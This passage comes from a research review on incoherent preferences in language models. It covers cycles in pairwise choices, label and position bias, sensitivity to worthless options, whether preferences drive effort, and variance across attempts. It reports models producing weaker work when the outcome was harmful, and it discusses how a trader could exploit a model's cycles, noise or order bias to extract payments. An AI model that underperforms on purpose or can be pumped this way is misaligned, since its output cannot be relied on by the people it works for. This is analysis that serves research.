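Chawla and colleagues first calculated how often each item won against all the others. They then fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' win rates into a choice frequency, requiring only that the curve never fall as the gap grows. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, which show how far answers from a single noisy ranking would depart from strong stochastic transitivity by chance. The real answers departed further in nearly all cases. Different wordings or orders of the options might have caused this, so they repeated the test with both held fixed. They found excess violations in all 27 combinations of model and question set that they list.

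The violations vary greatly in size. On average, the frequencies fell short of the condition by 0.02 percentage points more than chance would produce for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, and by 9.2 points more for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. A shortfall need not be a cycle, as the second row of the table shows. Chawla and colleagues give one example of a cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

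They conclude that no single ranking can explain the answers, however noisy. That is slightly too strong, because their test assumes equal noise for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' model gives each outcome its own amount of noise. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and that A's score has a standard deviation of 2 while the others have 0.3. The chooser then picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 88% and A over C 69%. The last figure is 19 points below the 88% that the condition requires, even though the choices come from one ranking and contain no cycle. But unequal noise can't explain the cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because majorities in such a model always follow the average scores.

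Chawla and colleagues explain the inconsistent choices as a model switching among several consistent rankings. They fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, and in most cases it predicted choices left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did. Human answers about the runaway car also split into several rankings. The most common one, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protected people of high status.

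On questions of fact, the different rankings look more like confusion than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Of the groups of three that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all groups. Uncertainty about Denver's size may lead a model to give contradictory answers even if it has no preference about Denver.

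The mixture doesn't explain every shortfall. In eight of the 28 combinations it reduced to a single ranking, including OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, which had one of the five largest shortfalls. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture from noise that affects several items together.

A mixture of preference rankings is an awkward case for anyone who thinks only preferences can be incoherent. No single ranking contains a cycle, so a cycle appears only when an observer pools answers that came from different rankings. A committee can produce the same pattern if different members attend each vote.

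### Labels, order and worthless options

Buchanan and Foster also offered models the same portfolio twice, once as Option A and once as Option B. An unbiased chooser would pick each label half the time. They scored this as

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)),

which is 1 for equal treatment and 0 for a model that always picks the same label. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. This costs nothing when the portfolios are identical, and Buchanan and Foster report that the bias appeared only then or when the portfolios were nearly identical.

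In another test, they added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the other two. It should have made no difference to the choice between the original pair. Their score for this is

2 / (1 + e^|D|),

where D is the change in the log-odds between the original two. The scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. On a single menu, a score of 0.122 would mean that a worthless option had changed the odds by a factor of about 15. Usually this changed how strongly a model favoured a portfolio and not which one it favoured.

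Larger models produce fewer cycles but seem to do worse here. However, they also respond more strongly to everything else on the menu. One extra percentage point of expected return moved the log-odds by 0.311 in Qwen3-8B and by 0.632 in Qwen3-14B. Dividing D by these numbers gives the change in return that would have had the same effect as the worthless option. The last column below gives rough estimates of this change, based on each model's average score.

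| Model | Groups of three without a contradiction | Score with a worthless third option | Equivalent change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 0.644 | 2.4 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.3% | 0.322 | 2.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 0.920 | 4.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 0.763 | 3.0 points |

Measured this way, the worthless option had about the same influence on both Qwen models and somewhat less on the larger Llama than on the smaller one. So the problem doesn't clearly get worse with size, but the larger models still have it.

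The low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found doesn't capture order effects. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would have looked indifferent. Such a model contradicts itself under Gustafsson's principle for telling outcomes apart, because nobody has a reason to care whether a portfolio is called A or B.

### Whether the rankings motivate anything

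Even if a model's answers are consistent, they might not express preferences in the sense a money-pump argument requires, because the model may not be willing to give up anything to get the options it picks.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. They first ranked outcomes for each of seven models, using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues, and the rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each prompt had two versions, one naming an outcome the model ranked high and the other naming one it ranked low.

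Three other models judged the two pieces of writing without knowing which outcome each was written for. Across 8,400 comparisons, excluding ties, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Pieces written after a plea to try hard won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could recognise better work.

The models did respond somewhat to consequences. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, their writing won only 40.5% of comparisons against writing for a competition with no sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so the models may have been showing a learned reaction to harmful requests rather than weighing outcomes.

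Effort on an essay is only one thing that a model could give up, and it may have been a poor one to test. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and found that the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but had little or no consistent effect on how well they did tasks. The rankings therefore seem to guide what models say about options more than how hard they work. This makes a cycle in a model's answers weaker evidence that the model would pay for each swap.

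### Trading against a language model

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that systems built to predict the next word are bound to have intransitive preferences, so someone could pump money from them. He reasons that choosing an action for its value has a different structure from choosing the most likely description of an action, and that word probabilities can't be made to fit the structure of values.

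Buchanan and Foster's account of how models choose supports part of this. The scores on a single menu always form a ranking because they are numbers, but nothing in the design of a language model makes the scores consistent across three separate menus. Contradictions are therefore possible, but the account doesn't show that they must occur. Training might make the scores consistent, and four of the twelve models showed no cycles when tested. But Goldstein's argument concerns everything a model could be asked, so results from 180 groups of portfolios can't refute it.

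Chadwick and colleagues, whom Andrews cites, exploited such contradictions with sequences of trades. The larger surveys of models' choices, by Mazeika and colleagues, Chawla and colleagues, and Buchanan and Foster, only asked questions, so their results don't measure how much a trader could take.

A patient trader could exploit even rare preference cycles if they persisted when the choices were repeated. A list of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million groups of three, so if only 1% of them formed cycles, there would be more than 200,000. But a model that contradicts itself because of noise may refuse the same swap next time.

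A trader can also profit from noise in a model's choices when the model has no preference cycle, much as the counterparty of the faulty trading program did. A model that ranks two options almost equally, and picks between them almost at random, will accept a swap for a very small fee nearly half the time, even if its ranking is consistent. A model that picked one of the three rankings in the voting paradox at random for each question would accept each of the dean's swaps about two times in three.

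The order of the options might be easier to exploit, since a trader could always list the swap first. Buchanan and Foster found that every model favoured portfolios with higher returns and lower risk, which should offer some protection against paying for nothing. But they averaged over both orders before checking this, while a trader would use only the more profitable one. If the trades took place in a single conversation, the model would also have an advantage it lacked in these tests, because it could see what it had already paid.

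### Variance across attempts

A January 2026 paper uses the word "incoherence" for yet another property. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They split its error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

and define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. Say the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has a squared error of only 4, but all of it is variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

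This measure doesn't depend on whether the model's choices form a cycle. A model with cyclic preferences would have no variance if it gave the same three answers every time, while a model with a single ranking but noisy choices would have a lot. The measure also needs a correct answer, and there isn't one for a choice between a parrot and a law about property. A model that gets stuck repeating a sentence scores well on this measure if it repeats the same sentence in every run.

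Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but longer attempts also showed more error-incoherence than shorter attempts at the same question. Model size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty, and variance made up a smaller share of their remaining errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

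The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a broken model which always gives the same answer counts as highly coherent. One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The author distinguished this from the consistency of errors *within* a single attempt, which the paper did not study and which is closer to what happens in a loop.

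The paper grew out of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an essay in which Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. In a survey, one group of people ranked animals, machines, organisations and well-known humans by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Readers of the essay replied that people were ranking simple things as more coherent. A thermostat was ranked as very coherent, but it only responds to temperature, and it would look much less purposeful outside the narrow conditions it was built for. One reader gave the example of an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree would never pull the lever when it needed water, but people would still call it coherent because its behaviour is easy to describe.

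Another reader called ants walking in circles after a misplaced scent trail "the archetypal example of incoherence". So when people answer a survey about coherence, some may be judging simple behaviour, others consistent goals, and others the absence of loops. The survey's results are therefore weak evidence about choices between options.

### Size and date

The Qwen3 models allow the closest comparison of repeated text, repeated actions and inconsistent choices, because separate teams measured each behavior at more than one model size.

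| What researchers measured in Qwen3 | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with repeated statements | 10.4% (8 billion parameters) | 5.4% (14 billion) |
| Responses with repeated digits | 18.9% (8 billion) | 22.0% (14 billion) |
| Looping actions when stacking blocks | 15.8% (4 billion) | 1.0% (30 billion) |
| Looping actions on the frozen lake | 32.0% (4 billion) | 37.7% (30 billion) |
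| Groups of three portfolios with a cycle | 4.3% (8 billion) | 1.7% (14 billion) |

Repetition fell with model size in some tasks and rose in others, while cycles became rarer, as they also did across Mazeika and colleagues' 23 models. If inconsistent choice means cycles, these results contradict both parts of the claim that scale removes repetition but leaves inconsistent choice.

The evidence for inconsistent choice is stronger if we include subtler faults. Some recent commercial models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, had a near-total bias towards a label, and every model that Chawla and colleagues tested departed from a single ranking with equal noise. But these departures were often smaller in newer, larger models. From Gemma 3 12B to Gemma 4 31B, they fell on all four question sets, for example from 8.6 to 3.3 percentage points on the runaway car questions. From Qwen 2.5 14B to Qwen 3.6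 35B, they fell on jokes and city populations but rose from 3.9 to 8.6 points on the runaway car questions. The later models are both newer and larger, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of size from that of better training.

The timing doesn't support the claim much either. Repeated text became uncommon in ordinary chatbots, then returned in newer reasoning models. Models still often repeat actions when a task is hard enough, as in the most difficult Wikipedia games. Nobody has published comparable tests of how the strongest models of late 2026 choose between options.

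None of these studies measured repeated text, repeated actions and inconsistent choices in the same models under the same conditions. Qwen3-8B comes closest because separate papers cover all three, but their tests differed. The text came from problems that tend to cause loops, the actions came from long tasks with tools, and the choices were single tokens with no reasoning beforehand. A model that can reason before choosing might notice a contradiction and correct it, or it might keep switching between the two options and never answer.
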